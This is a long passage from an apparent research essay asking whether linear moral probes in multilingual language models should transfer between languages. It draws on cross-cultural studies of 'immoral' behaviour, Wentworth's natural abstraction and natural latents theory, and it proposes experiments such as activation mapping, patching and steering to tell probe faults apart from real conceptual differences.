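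In the third survey, American and Chinese participants also rated how harmful and how uncivilised each behaviour was. Across the 26 behaviours, the share of Americans who called a behaviour immoral correlated at 0.92 with its harmfulness and 0.75 with its incivility. For the Chinese participants, the correlations were 0.27 and 0.83. The two groups largely agreed about which behaviours were harmful (a correlation of 0.80) and differed mainly in which ones they called immoral.

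A poor translation could explain some of this, but probably not all of it. Students in Hong Kong took the second survey in Chinese, and their answers fell between those of Beijing students and Westerners. They differed significantly from Beijing students on nine behaviours and from Westerners on eight, while Beijing students and Westerners differed on 15. Communities that share a written language can therefore use the same moral word differently, and a probe trained on "Chinese" text may combine their usages.

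Dranseika, Berniūnas and Silius (2018), in *Immorality and Bu Daode, Unculturedness and Bu Wenming*, also found that Americans separate immoral behaviour from uncultured behaviour much more sharply than Chinese speakers do. Berniūnas later compared their lists of immoral acts with lists from Mongolia. The Mongolian term, *yos surtakhuun*, was coined in the early Soviet period to translate the European notion of morality. *Yos* on its own means something like the proper way of doing things.

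| Participants | Most common examples of "immoral" behaviour |
|---|---|
| 60 Americans | Killing (82%), stealing (78%), cheating (42%) |
| 57 Chinese | Being loud (49%), littering (47%), spitting (42%) |
| 49 Mongolians | Disrespect (33%), lying (16%), disturbing or burdening others (16%) |

Only two of the Mongolian participants mentioned killing. This evidence is preliminary, because most participants were students who answered at the end of a longer questionnaire and gave about three examples each. People also list the examples that come to mind first, so their lists leave out other things they would call immoral if asked.

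The philosopher Edouard Machery argues that if the distinction between moral and other norms were basic to human thought, every language would have words for it, as every language has words for "ought", "good" and "bad". Since many languages don't, he concludes that morality as a separate domain is a product of particular historical circumstances. Berniūnas mentions one possible origin, Elizabeth Anscombe's suggestion that the Western idea of moral obligation began with belief in divine law and remained after that belief declined.

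Machery rejects a shared moral domain, but his argument depends on "good" and "bad" being universal, so it supports a shared evaluation. The argument is weakest where he infers how people think from the words they have, because people may treat some norms as special without having a name for them. Psychologists in the tradition of Elliot Turiel test for this by asking people whether an act would still be wrong if an authority permitted it, and whether it would be wrong in other places. If people answer yes to both, the psychologists classify the norm as moral rather than conventional.

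This test gives mixed results. Berniūnas, Dranseika and Sousa used it in Mongolia and found that participants treated violations in all five of Haidt's domains as moral (*Are there different moral domains?*). So Mongolians may treat violations involving harm as moral in Turiel's sense even if they associate their word for morality mainly with respect. But Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015) found that people condemned acts less severely when they had happened long ago or far away, or when an authority had approved them (*Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*). Moral condemnation may therefore be less general than Turiel's test assumes.

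There is strong evidence that the English and Chinese words for "immoral" cover different acts. It is less clear that this difference in vocabulary reflects a deeper difference in how people classify norms.

### When values conflict

Two societies can approve of the same things and still rank them differently. Curry and colleagues could not measure this, because their coders recorded only whether a value was present. But they had the impression from reading the ethnographies that rankings varied. Some societies seemed to put family before the group and others the reverse, and keeping the peace sometimes seemed to override the duty of revenge. Their theory predicts such variation, because different societies face different problems of cooperation.

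Rankings can also vary within one tradition. In another comment on the study, the philosopher David Wong cites Confucius's view that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep. The later Confucian Xunzi held that a son should follow what is right rather than his father when the two conflict. On both views, loyalty to one's father and respect for property are important.

A third comment, by Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, describes an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another. The player who had worked more thought it fairer to divide the earnings in proportion to work, while the other preferred an equal split. A difference between two groups' rankings may therefore reflect their interests, even if their moral concepts are the same.

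Cultures may also differ in how much weight they give to intentions. In 2016, Clark Barrett and colleagues compared eight small-scale societies with two Western ones. People in all ten gave some weight to intentions or mitigating circumstances, but the amount varied greatly between societies and between types of wrongdoing. The paper *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* points out that people everywhere judge some cases only by what happened. Societies could therefore differ in how often people judge this way, rather than in whether they understand intentions.

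Malagasy people understand how intention affects blame, including in cases of incest. Yet Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, found that Malagasy people expect incest to bring catastrophe even when the couple don't know they are related. Astuti and Bloch argue that incest also raises a separate and more troubling question about society itself, which the couple's innocence doesn't answer. The expectation of catastrophe therefore doesn't show that Malagasy people disregard intention in moral judgment.

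### Moral questionnaires across countries

Questionnaires can measure how strongly people hold a value if scores are comparable across countries. Scores on the short form of the original Moral Foundations Questionnaire were not. In PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures*, Mohammad Atari said his main goal for the revision was a tool based on a diverse sample. The revised version reached scalar invariance for every foundation except purity.

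This result is compatible with real differences between cultures. People who design questionnaires usually keep the items that work well and drop the rest. A comparable loyalty scale therefore shows that some questions about loyalty work the same way across populations, but those questions may not cover everything each population means by loyalty. Duties that only one community recognises are unlikely to appear in a questionnaire written for many communities.

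Purity may have failed because it covers more than one concern. Curry and colleagues deny that it is a distinct moral domain, and Zakharin and Bates separated it from sanctity. Or people may share a single concern but apply it to different things, such as food in one place and sex in another.

### What the four claims predict for a probe

None of these studies tested a language model, so the following predictions are inferences. They assume that the model has learned how speakers of each language use moral words, which is doubtful for languages with little training data.

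| Claim | Human evidence | Prediction for a probe if the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Every language has a word for "good" | Fairly good, mainly from linguistics | Some direction separates good from bad in every language, though it may not be the same one |
| People everywhere approve of some acts | Good for helping family and respecting property, thin for fairness | Speakers of every language label simple cases the same way, so disagreement over labels can't explain a failure |
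| The moral has the same boundary everywhere | Poor for the word "immoral", mixed for Turiel's test | A probe of moral against non-moral text meets consistent labels in every language |
| Values have the same ranking everywhere | Little support | A good/bad probe meets consistent labels even on dilemmas |

The second claim suggests a control. A researcher could test an English good/bad probe on pairs of simple cases in Swahili, such as a woman who feeds her hungry brother and one who lets him starve. Swahili speakers would almost certainly label these cases the same way English speakers do. If the probe failed on them, different moral standards would be an unlikely explanation. The model might still encode the same judgements along another direction, as in language B.

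For simple acts like feeding a brother, a researcher might start with only a 5 percent credence that the two languages have different concepts. With the invented figures used earlier, a failed transfer would raise it to about 7 percent. A higher starting credence would be reasonable for the question of which matters count as moral at all.

The boundary matters most for probes that separate moral from neutral text or immoral acts from other wrongs. Suppose a probe of the second kind is trained on the majority answers of Buchtel's Western students. Judged by the Beijing majority's answers, it would misclassify killing, and also spitting if it scored spitting as most Westerners do. Both errors would reflect a real difference in usage between the two groups. A good/bad probe would not misclassify killing, because both groups call killing wrong.

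Differences in how communities rank values should appear mainly in dilemmas. An English probe might correctly score loyalty above betrayal and honesty above lying in another language, but fail on stories in which a son must choose between lying and betraying his father. Similarly, when Kozlowski and colleagues tested political personas, scores stayed stable for ordinary actions but reversed for contested issues. Differences in how much weight communities give to intentions could also cause failures. A community that judges mainly by outcomes may see little moral difference between two texts that describe the same damage, once done by accident and once on purpose. Poor accuracy on such pairs would not be a fault in the probe.

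The human evidence fits the view that cultures share a general distinction between good and bad but vary more in categories such as loyalty and purity. If models have learned this pattern, a good/bad direction should transfer between languages better than directions for particular categories. Hu and colleagues found poor transfer for loyalty between English and Chinese, which is consistent with this prediction, but they did not test a general good/bad probe for comparison.

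A fair comparison would account for some categories being hard to separate even within one language. Suppose that a good/bad probe's accuracy falls from 95 percent in English to 90 percent in Swahili, while a loyalty probe's falls from 80 to 60 percent. If chance is 50 percent, the good/bad probe keeps 40 of its 45 points above chance, and the loyalty probe keeps only 10 of its 30. The researcher should also check whether the good/bad probe separates good weather from bad weather. If it does, it may have transferred so well because it tracks the broadest sense of "good", and its transfer would be little evidence about morality.

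## Whether goodness is a concept that different learners converge on

People in different cultures may agree about good and bad because they share a biology and have to live with other people. A language model doesn't have that biology, although it learns from people who do. Whether it learns the same concept depends partly on how much of the concept comes from the world and how much from the people who use it.

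The natural abstraction hypothesis is that many different learners of the same world arrive at the same high-level concepts. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth has developed it since about 2020. If this holds for goodness, a model should learn much the same concept from English text as from Swahili text, and a probe that fails to transfer between the two languages is probably faulty.

### Why trees might be natural

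An abstraction is a summary that leaves out most of the detail. In Wentworth's account, a natural abstraction keeps the information that is relevant far away and drops the rest. A tree's size and shape have a predictable effect on someone across a field, but the exact positions of its molecules don't, because the random motion of the air in between masks their effect. Learners with limited memory can't keep everything, so they should all keep roughly the same information.

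In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth uses this idea to explain why image networks of various designs have a single neuron or direction that responds to trees. He thinks networks develop one because they don't have the capacity to track every molecule. Training for prediction can't be the whole explanation, because a simulation of every molecule in a forest would predict the forest perfectly and contain all the facts about its trees, but no simple part of it would stand for "tree". By the same reasoning, a model could contain all the information about which deeds are good without having a direction for goodness.

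Wentworth gave a 70 percent chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction, including neural networks, would develop a simple representation of human values. One objection is that human values seem too messy to be a natural abstraction, since evolution produced them as a jumble of urges that happened to help our ancestors reproduce. Wentworth replies that trees are a jumble too, and "tree" is still a useful summary of what one tree has in common with distant ones. He thinks "human" is a natural abstraction like "tree", and that people have values roughly as trees have branching patterns.

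Wentworth has since said that the essay did not clearly separate two claims. He endorses the claim that the things people value, such as other people, are natural abstractions, but he is agnostic about whether human values themselves are. He suspects that niceness and cooperation are more likely to be natural abstractions than values as a whole, though perhaps only in a world full of human minds. The distinction matters for a moral probe because a model could have the same concepts of lying, promises and pain in every language and still represent different acts as bad depending on the language.

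### When one learner's concept translates into another's

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turned part of the hypothesis into a theorem. They start from a problem associated with the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, that two models can make exactly the same predictions but have completely different internal structures. A latent, or hidden variable, is something a model uses to explain its data without observing it directly. The theorem gives conditions under which a latent in one such model must still be a function of the latents in the other.

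Suppose two learners, Alice and Bob, observe the same two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and give the same probability to every combination of observations. Each uses a hidden variable to explain how the two parts are related. The theorem depends on two conditions.

A variable Λ satisfies mediation if the parts are independent once its value is known:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

For example, the bias of a die mediates between its rolls, because someone who knows the bias learns nothing about the next roll from the previous one.

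Λ satisfies redundancy if either part is enough to work it out, so that there are functions f₁ and f₂ with

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

The colour of a bicycle is redundant in this sense if any small patch of a photograph of the bicycle reveals it.

A natural latent satisfies both conditions. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. The temperature can be determined from any chunk of the gas, and once it is known, the molecules in one chunk provide almost no further information about those in a distant chunk.

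The theorem is that Alice can be sure her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever explanation Bob uses, if and only if her variable is a natural latent.

To see why a natural latent is enough, let R be any redundant variable and let B be Bob's variable, which mediates. Fix a value of B, and let p be the probability that R then has some particular value r. Because R equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂), it has the value r exactly when both functions do. Each of them has the value r with probability p, and they are independent because X₁ and X₂ are independent given B. So

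p = p × p

and p must be 0 or 1. Knowing B therefore removes all doubt about R.

For the other direction, suppose Alice's variable is a function of Bob's whichever mediating variable he chooses. Bob could choose B = X₁, which mediates because X₁ and X₂ are independent once X₁ is known. Alice's variable must then be a function of X₁. Bob could equally have chosen X₂, so it must also be a function of X₂, which makes it redundant.

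The guarantee holds in only one direction, because Bob's variable may contain a lot that Alice's leaves out. If both are natural latents, however, each determines the other, so the two learners have the same concept up to a change of labels. The result resembles reference magnetism, the idea that some properties are especially easy to refer to, but here the structure of the data determines which variables are privileged, and some data have no natural latent.

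### A coin tossed in two batches

Wentworth and Lorell work through an example in which someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 tosses. Before the tosses, every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

The bias mediates exactly, because the tosses are independent once it is known. The majority result is nearly redundant, because the two batches have different majorities less than 2 percent of the time, by a rough calculation.

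Wentworth and Lorell measure the remaining doubt in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of doubt about which side won the first. A rough calculation gives nearly the same figure. A thousand tosses give the bias to within about 0.03, so the winner is in real doubt only if the bias is between 0.47 and 0.53. That range covers 6 percent of the possible biases, and each leaves roughly one bit of doubt, so the average is about 0.06 bits.

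The approximate version of the theorem puts a limit on how much doubt about a redundant variable remains for someone who knows a mediating one:

remaining doubt ≤ mediation error + 2 × redundancy error

For the coin, the limit is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, so someone who knows the bias can nearly always say which side won.

The reverse doesn't hold, because you can't tell from heads winning whether the coin lands heads 55 or 95 percent of the time. So the majority result is redundant, but it doesn't mediate between the two batches, because they have more in common than which side won.

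The theorem is usable because it tolerates error. Two batches of tosses can always disagree, so an exact version would not apply to the majority result, let alone to a concept as untidy as goodness. The tolerance also answers one of the objections in *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a review of Wentworth's earlier work by Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner. They objected that his theorems concerned infinite limits, whereas real learners deal with finite systems.

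But the guarantee weakens quickly as the errors grow. Suppose half the deeds in a collection of texts are good, so that goodness starts with one bit of uncertainty, and either part of a text reveals it with 95 percent accuracy. Each part can then leave up to 0.29 bits of uncertainty. Even with perfect mediation, the theorem allows Bob's variable to leave up to 0.57 bits, which ensures only that it predicts goodness correctly at least 71 percent of the time. If each part is 89 percent accurate, that limit can reach the original one bit. The theorem then guarantees nothing, though Bob's variable might still predict goodness very well.

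Chan, Lang and Jenner also objected that the definitions depend on how one divides the world into variables. The 2025 theorem doesn't remove this difficulty, because it assumes that Alice and Bob agree on what X₁ and X₂ are. Wentworth answers that physics is local, so regions of space provide an obvious division. That works well for a gas, but it is less clear how to divide a story about a theft, whose parts could be the two halves of the text, the deed and the neighbours' reaction, or something else.

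### What has to be true before a failed transfer counts

An English probe's failure on Swahili text is evidence against goodness being a natural latent only if the texts in the two languages support the same predictions, goodness satisfies mediation and redundancy, and the probe reads the variable that satisfies them. Each of these conditions is open to doubt.

In stories by people who accept the Brahmin mourning rule, the son's visit to the barber makes an angry reaction from relatives more likely, but in most English stories it doesn't. If X₁ is the deed and X₂ is the reaction, learners of the two sets of stories disagree about how X₁ and X₂ are related, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. It does allow Alice and Bob to disagree about other things, so a researcher could restrict the comparison to deeds that get the same reaction everywhere, such as feeding a hungry brother. The model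 must also have been trained on enough Swahili to predict those reactions well.

The two conditions may also fail for goodness. For example, the sentence "She returned the wallet with the money" might be paired with one that ends "without the money". The first four words are the same in both, so a reader can't tell from them which deed is good, and goodness isn't redundant across the two halves of the sentence. Researchers match pairs this way so that a probe can't use length or topic to identify the good deed. The best texts for testing a probe are therefore poor examples of the redundancy that the theorem needs. A model could still have learned goodness from longer texts, in which the deed, the victim's response and later gossip each indicate whether the deed was good.

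Mediation is harder to satisfy, even in long texts. Neighbours who hear about the wallet will probably mention it, so the deed and the reaction have much more in common than a verdict of "good". Goodness could at best be one part of a larger natural latent that also covers who did what to whom. Being one part is still useful, because the proof that Bob's variable determines Alice's only needs Alice's to be redundant. So if goodness is redundant, any learner that fully explains the connection between the deed and the reaction has enough information to work out goodness.

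A model can contain the information about goodness without having a direction that a linear probe can find. Under the theorem, Alice's variable is a function of Bob's, but that function can be arbitrarily complicated. Suppose a model marks a text as good when two coordinates have the same sign, at (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and as bad when the signs differ, at (1, −1) or (−1, 1). The product of the coordinates always separates good from bad, but no linear probe can classify all four points correctly. Language B from the first section is an easier case, because the same variable lies along a different axis. In both cases, goodness could be a perfect natural latent even though the English probe fails. Chan, Lang and Jenner similarly objected that Wentworth's results did not cover how a learner encodes an abstraction, and Wentworth agreed.

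Alice and Bob are separate learners, while a multilingual model is a single learner that processes English and Swahili with the same weights. If an English probe transfers to Swahili, the shared weights may be the reason, so the transfer is only weak evidence that independent learners would agree. A failure to transfer is also weak evidence that they would disagree, because a large model has room to store the same distinction twice.

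Personas are even further from the theorem's setting, because one learner is predicting two kinds of speaker. Whether a warlord approves of a massacre is presumably the most useful variable for predicting what the warlord will say about it. A learner with a natural concept of approval should therefore give the massacre different scores under different personas, so a probe that reads this concept will look unstable even if the concept never changes.

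### Natural ingredients, unnatural totals

Some inputs to a moral judgement may be natural even if the overall judgement is not. Suppose kindness and loyalty vary independently across a collection of stories. Each half of a story reveals whether the main character is kind and whether she is loyal, and the halves have nothing else in common. People in community A call her good if she is kind, while people in community B call her good if she is loyal.

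| Main character | Verdict in A | Verdict in B |
|---|---|---|
| Kind and loyal | Good | Good |
| Kind but disloyal | Good | Bad |
| Unkind but loyal | Bad | Good |
| Unkind and disloyal | Bad | Bad |

The natural latent is the pair (kindness, loyalty), and anyone who knows the pair can work out both verdicts. Each verdict is redundant, because a reader can work it out from either half of the story. But neither verdict mediates between the halves, since knowing that A calls someone good doesn't tell us whether she is loyal, and we can still learn that from either half. We also can't work out B's verdict from A's.

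If the four kinds of character are equally common, a probe trained on A's verdicts will match B's only half the time. The failed transfer reflects a real difference in what people call good. But A and B still share every natural concept in the example, so the failure isn't evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis.

The human evidence fits this picture fairly well. In Buchtel and colleagues' study, American and Chinese participants largely agreed about which behaviours were harmful but disagreed about which were immoral. Curry and colleagues studied seven kinds of cooperation that are supposed to solve problems that arise wherever people live together. Harm and cooperation therefore look like better candidates for natural abstractions than goodness as a whole.

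Chan, Lang and Jenner describe a similar issue with physical quantities. A learner that watches a gear could track its speed and temperature, or any of infinitely many weighted sums of the two. The hypothesis requires that most learners settle on speed and temperature and ignore the weighted sums, so that the set of natural abstractions is roughly discrete. If overall goodness is a weighted sum of care, fairness, loyalty and so on, it looks like one of the sums that learners would ignore, and every community could have its own weights.

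The best reply in defence of overall goodness is that people act on totals. Whether neighbours trust someone, marry into her family or drive her out of the village depends on what they think of her overall, and what they do affects much else. A total that nobody would pick out from physics alone can become worth tracking because many people use it. In the table, this would mean adding data on the neighbours' later conduct. A learner that had to predict this conduct would have to track each community's verdict, but it could still represent the two verdicts separately.

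### Whether values depend on the valuer

What counts as good may depend much more on the creatures that use the word, including their instincts and history, than what counts as a tree, which depends mostly on the trees themselves. Learners without human disgust, for instance, might see no reason to group bodily dirt with disloyalty and theft. If so, a learner could know every fact about a deed and have no use for human moral categories, just as it could know the wavelength of every light and have no use for our boundary between red and orange.

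This is a serious objection to the idea that any intelligent learner would arrive at the human concept of goodness on its own. It is weaker for a language model, which has to predict people. A visitor to Hare's island who wants to know whom the islanders will honour has to learn which men they call good, even if he doesn't admire them himself. A language model has to learn what people call good for the same reason, if it is to predict human text well.

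But the visitor learns a fact about the islanders. In the terms used for personas, this is attributed goodness, and the argument doesn't imply that a model will endorse it. The argument also doesn't support a single standard for everyone, because a visitor to two islands would have to learn two standards.

Wentworth's more recent *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (2025) goes further in this direction by separating a person's values from goodness. He takes a person's values to be roughly whatever they yearn for when they imagine it, and goodness to be the messages people spread about what others should value. In many times and places, people have used these messages to condemn attraction between men, usually without making the attraction go away. Readers replied that people often absorb such messages until the messages feel like their own desires, and Wentworth accepted that a message then becomes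 part of the person's values.

If goodness consists of messages, different learners should converge on part of it. Wentworth thinks that rules such as "don't steal" spread because they help build a society in which people can trust each other, so many communities should arrive at them. He suspects that rules about obeying elders spread partly because they make children easier to manage, that rules about cleanliness come from instincts that some people have more strongly than others, and that political forces produce other rules. We have less reason to expect these rules to have the same content everywhere. A probe might then transfer well for theft and badly for obedience or cleanliness, and both results would be accurate. This is speculative because the essay offers no data. The essay also describes what people say is good without settling whether they are right.

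The hypothesis also doesn't require every learner to have every concept. Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of someone who has never seen snow and so lacks the concept, but would learn it from a few examples. A model trained on almost no text about Brahmin mourning may be in the same position. If it quickly learned the rule from some examples, its earlier failure would show a gap in its training data rather than a different concept of goodness.

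### Evidence from networks

Whether learners converge in practice is an empirical question. Chan, Lang and Jenner complained in 2023 that nobody had run a major experimental test of the hypothesis, more than three years after Wentworth began the work.

The related evidence is mixed. Separately trained image networks often develop similar internal features and learn to classify examples in a similar order. But Li and colleagues found in 2015 that some features appear in one network and not in another. McCoy, Min and Linzen found in 2019 that copies of the language model BERT from different training runs generalised differently to new tasks. In 2023, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda found that networks trained on a problem from abstract algebra learned different representations, even with the same architecture and the same order of training data.

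Wentworth and Lorell are more optimistic. They point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they had to consider every conceivable meaning, and that engineers can merge separately trained networks. They also cite the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed in 2024. It holds that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The main evidence is that as vision models and language models get larger, they agree more about which items are close together and which are far apart.

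This kind of comparison, like Laakso and Cottrell's, ignores the direction in which a network stores a distinction. If the distances still match, as they can in language B, a moral direction's failure to transfer is not evidence against the Platonic hypothesis. Evidence against it would have to show that networks differ in which deeds they represent as similar, and that these differences don't shrink as the networks improve. A failure in a small model, or in a language that was rare in the model's training data, is weak evidence about whether larger models will converge.

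Critics of the Platonic hypothesis have a simpler explanation for the convergence. Today's networks all have similar designs and learn from photographs, text and code that people made, at human scale. They might be converging on the human record of the world rather than on anything a very different learner would find. This objection seems stronger for goodness than for trees. A photograph of a tree depends mostly on the tree, but nearly all the training data about goodness is somebody's opinion, and two models trained on the same opinions will probably agree.

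None of this general evidence concerns moral concepts, and the little that does comes from studies with other aims. Ethical-framework probes failed when swapped between a Llama and a Qwen model, but this is little evidence either way, because separately trained networks need not share coordinates. Hämmerl and colleagues' separate models for each language are more relevant. The German and English models were trained on mostly different text, yet they closely matched in which actions they classed as good. But the actions were not chosen to bring out cultural differences, and the two cultures have much in common, so the result is better evidence of convergence on simple cases than on goodness in general.

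## Experiments that could tell the readings apart

When a researcher's English probe fails on Swahili, seven tests would narrow down what went wrong in that one model. The researcher doesn't need to know whether all learners converge on goodness. The first three tests take little effort and mostly rule out ordinary faults. The others need new texts, new raters or changes to the model's activations while it runs.

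| Test | Prediction if the probe is at fault | Prediction if the moral concepts differ | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Use pair accuracy | It returns to the English level if only the threshold moved | It stays low where the concepts differ | Whether a moved threshold is an irrelevant offset or a stricter local standard |
| 2. Refit the probe in Swahili | The new probe works on unseen text | The new probe works on unseen text | Whether the new direction represents goodness or something that goes with it |
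| 3. Compare with two English datasets | The loss between languages is no larger than the loss within English | The loss between languages is larger | Whether the extra loss is specific to morality |
| 4. Map Swahili onto English using non-moral sentences | The English probe works again after mapping | The map works for other concepts but not for moral ones | Whether the model has a second concept or stores the same one separately |
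| 5. Use texts and raters from both cultures | Failures disappear with better texts | The Swahili probe follows Swahili raters where the two groups disagree | Whether the model endorses the local judgement or attributes it to speakers |
| 6. Add the English direction while the model works in Swahili | Judgements change as they do in English | Judgements change little, or change for different acts | Whether directions with the same effect pick out the same acts as good |
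| 7. Predict the failures from human data | Failures follow rare words, long sentences and bad translations | Failures follow the items on which people differ | Whether disagreement about cases amounts to a different concept |

### Thresholds, refitting and baselines

Pair accuracy comes first because it takes no extra work if the texts are already in pairs. Xu and colleagues used it throughout their 16-language study. A similar test can separate a uniform shift in a model's verdicts from a change in its moral priorities. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) fits an equation that uses the moral considerations in a dilemma, such as care and loyalty, to predict how harshly a model judges it. If the model is one point harsher about everything in Arabic, only the equation's intercept changes. A change in the ranking of the weights, such as loyalty moving above care, is much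 better evidence of a moral difference.

Refitting the probe on Swahili text is worth doing early. If the new probe fails on unseen text, that suggests the model hasn't learned the distinction in Swahili, or at least not in a form a linear probe can find, and there may be no Swahili concept to compare with the English one. Success wouldn't separate the two readings, since both predict that a new probe will work.

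Researchers can use the baseline to work out how much of the loss to attribute to the language. Suppose an English probe is 95 percent accurate on new sentences from its own dataset, 80 percent on a second English dataset and 75 percent on a Swahili translation of that second dataset. Accuracy drops 20 points in total, but 15 of those points are lost when the dataset changes, so only the other five need an explanation that involves Swahili.

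Probes vary a lot in how much performance they lose within English, and some directions still work after large changes in the type of text. In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained probes for ten values, including patriotism, equality and curiosity, in six open models with between 3 and 9 billion parameters. They trained the probes on short, abstract explanations of each value, then applied them to stories and to written reasoning about decisions. In one story, children spend hours deciphering a diary they found in an attic, and the word "curiosity" never appears. In all six models, texts about a value scored higher on that value's probe than texts about the other values did.

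If a curiosity probe trained on definitions works on English stories but fails on a good Swahili translation of the same stories, the change of text type doesn't plausibly explain the failure. But the study tested only English, and GPT-4o wrote much of the material and scored the training texts word by word. The probes also measure whether a text is about a value, not whether what it describes is good, so a patriotism probe might give a high score to a story about treason.

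### A map fitted on non-moral sentences

The remaining gap may arise because the model represents everything a little differently in Swahili, not just morality. A probe for tense or temperature would then fail too. To test this, a researcher can use sentences with no moral content, such as "The kettle is on the stove", to learn a mapping between Swahili and English activations, and then check whether the same mapping works for moral text.

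For matched sentences i in the two languages, the researcher looks for the matrix M and the offset k that minimise

Σ |h_English(i) − M·h_Swahili(i) − k|²

A Swahili moral text then gets the score w·(M·h + k) − t, where w and t come from the English probe. No moral sentence has influenced M or k.

In language B, good texts lie at (0, 1) and bad ones at (0, −1). Suppose two neutral sentences lie at (2, 1) and (1, 3) in English, and their translations lie at (−1, 2) and (−3, 1) in B. A quarter turn maps the translations back to the originals. It also moves B's good texts to (1, 0) and its bad ones to (−1, 0), and the English probe now classifies them all correctly. The test can therefore detect that the moral direction differs between the two languages only because all of B's representations are rotated relative to English.

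But suppose the translations lie at (2, 1) and (1, 3), exactly where the English sentences do. The map then leaves every point in place, and the English probe still fails on B's moral texts, so only the moral distinction differs. This result would support the difference reading most, because a general difference in encoding can't produce it.

Such a result would not prove that the model has learned a different moral concept. If nearly all the moral text in a model's Swahili training data comes from one source, such as translated scripture, the model may have learned to encode goodness separately in that language without learning a different concept.

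A technical problem could also produce the same result. In a model with 2,048 coordinates, M has about 4.2 million entries. Sentences about kettles barely vary along the moral direction, so they provide little information about where M should send it. Fitting methods that keep the entries of M small will then shrink the moral direction almost to nothing, and the English probe will fail regardless of what the model represents. Allowing only rotations helps because a rotation can't shrink anything, but if the data don't constrain a direction, the rotation can still send it to the wrong place.

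A better safeguard is to fit the map on data that includes sentences that evaluate without moralising, such as sentences about ripe and rotten fruit, and then test it on abstract non-moral concepts that it was not fitted on. If the map works for probability and age but fails for goodness, that is evidence that the models' moral concepts differ, rather than that the map is faulty. However, if a model has one general direction for anything good, including the fruit sentences may be enough to make the moral probe transfer. Success would then be evidence that the models share a general concept of good, not a specifically moral one.

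### Moving concepts between languages

The control map assumes that ordinary concepts have counterparts in both languages. The best evidence for this comes from activation patching, in which researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another and see how the output changes. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used this method on Llama 2 7B as it translated single words. The model translated "book" from German into Italian in one run and "lemon" from French into Chinese in another. They copied the activation at the end of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time.

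Copying at layers 0 to 11 had no effect, and the model still wrote the Chinese word for lemon. Copying at layers 12 to 16 made it write the Italian word for lemon, and copying at later layers made it write the Italian word for book. The model had apparently determined the output language before the concept.

This doesn't yet show that the concept is the same in every language, so Dumas and colleagues tried averaging. If an activation is the sum of a part for the concept and a part for the language,

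z = z_concept + z_language

then averaging over several languages leaves the concept intact and blurs only the language. If the two parts are entangled, the average should be a muddle. The model translated the averaged representations better than those from a single language pair. It could also write definitions from them, about as good as the ones it wrote when asked directly, and the translation result held in several other models.

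Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, repeated the test with 398 noun concepts on 26 training snapshots of EuroLLM-1.7B, a European multilingual model. Shared concepts appeared early, but how well a language was aligned with them depended on its share of the training data. The training data contain no Swahili, and the model largely failed to translate words into or out of it. If a moral probe failed on Swahili in this model, the failure would therefore not be evidence about Swahili speakers' moral concepts.

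Körner and colleagues also read the outputs and found that patching sometimes raised the score without improving the underlying ability to translate. The unpatched model often copied words that look English, such as the French *coin*, which means "corner". Some of the gain came from the patched model translating such words instead of copying them. Similar false successes are likely when patching moral concepts.

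These results cover only nouns, most of them simple. Dumas and colleagues say that more complex concepts might behave differently, and that they did not study words specific to one language, such as the German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods and close to nature. The results may not hold for "filial", which is more like *Waldeinsamkeit* than like a simple noun such as "lemon".

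Their definition experiment could be adapted to such words. A researcher could average the representation of "betrayal" over several European languages, insert it into a prompt for a Chinese definition, and compare the result with the definition the model writes for the Chinese word. If only the definition of the Chinese word mentioned failing one's parents, that would be some evidence that the model's Chinese concept is broader.

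### Texts and raters from both cultures

Translated texts can't contain a moral idea that their source lacks, and texts written separately in two languages differ in topic and style. A study therefore needs texts by English speakers, texts by Swahili speakers, and a translation of each into the other language. If a probe trained on English texts fails on the Swahili speakers' texts but works on their English translations, the failure is due to the language. If it fails on the translations too, the failure is due to what Swahili speakers write about or how they judge it.

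Existing studies cover only part of this design. Skórski's Polish translations kept the labels given to the English posts, so they can't show whether Poles would judge the posts the same way. Single words may lose more in translation than whole posts. *One Model, Many Morals* translated a dictionary of moral words into five languages and back, with native speakers checking doubtful entries. The average similarity between the original and back-translated words was 0.81 for Hindi, 0.74 for Chinese and 0.68 for Arabic. A study that built its Arabic texts on such a dictionary might find worse transfer because of the translation alone.

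Once people from both communities have labelled every text, the most informative experiment would be to train a Swahili probe only on the texts they agree about and test it on the ones they disagree about. If its predictions matched the Swahili raters' labels, the model would have to represent something about local judgement. If they matched the English raters' labels, the model would seem to be applying an English standard in Swahili.

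Either outcome should be interpreted cautiously. Goodness by the English standard and approval by Swahili speakers coincide on the agreed items, so the probe may pick up whichever is more prominent in the activations, even if both are present. Disagreement among raters also limits how closely the probe can match them. If Swahili speakers agree with one another on only 70 percent of the disputed items, a probe that matches a typical rater 65 percent of the time is doing well.

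### Steering one language with another's direction

The tests so far only read activations. Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model runs, which shows whether the direction affects its answers. The researcher would add the English moral direction while the model judges Swahili cases, then compare the effect with the effects of the Swahili direction and a random direction of the same length. The random direction is a control, because almost any large change to the activations can disturb a model's answers.

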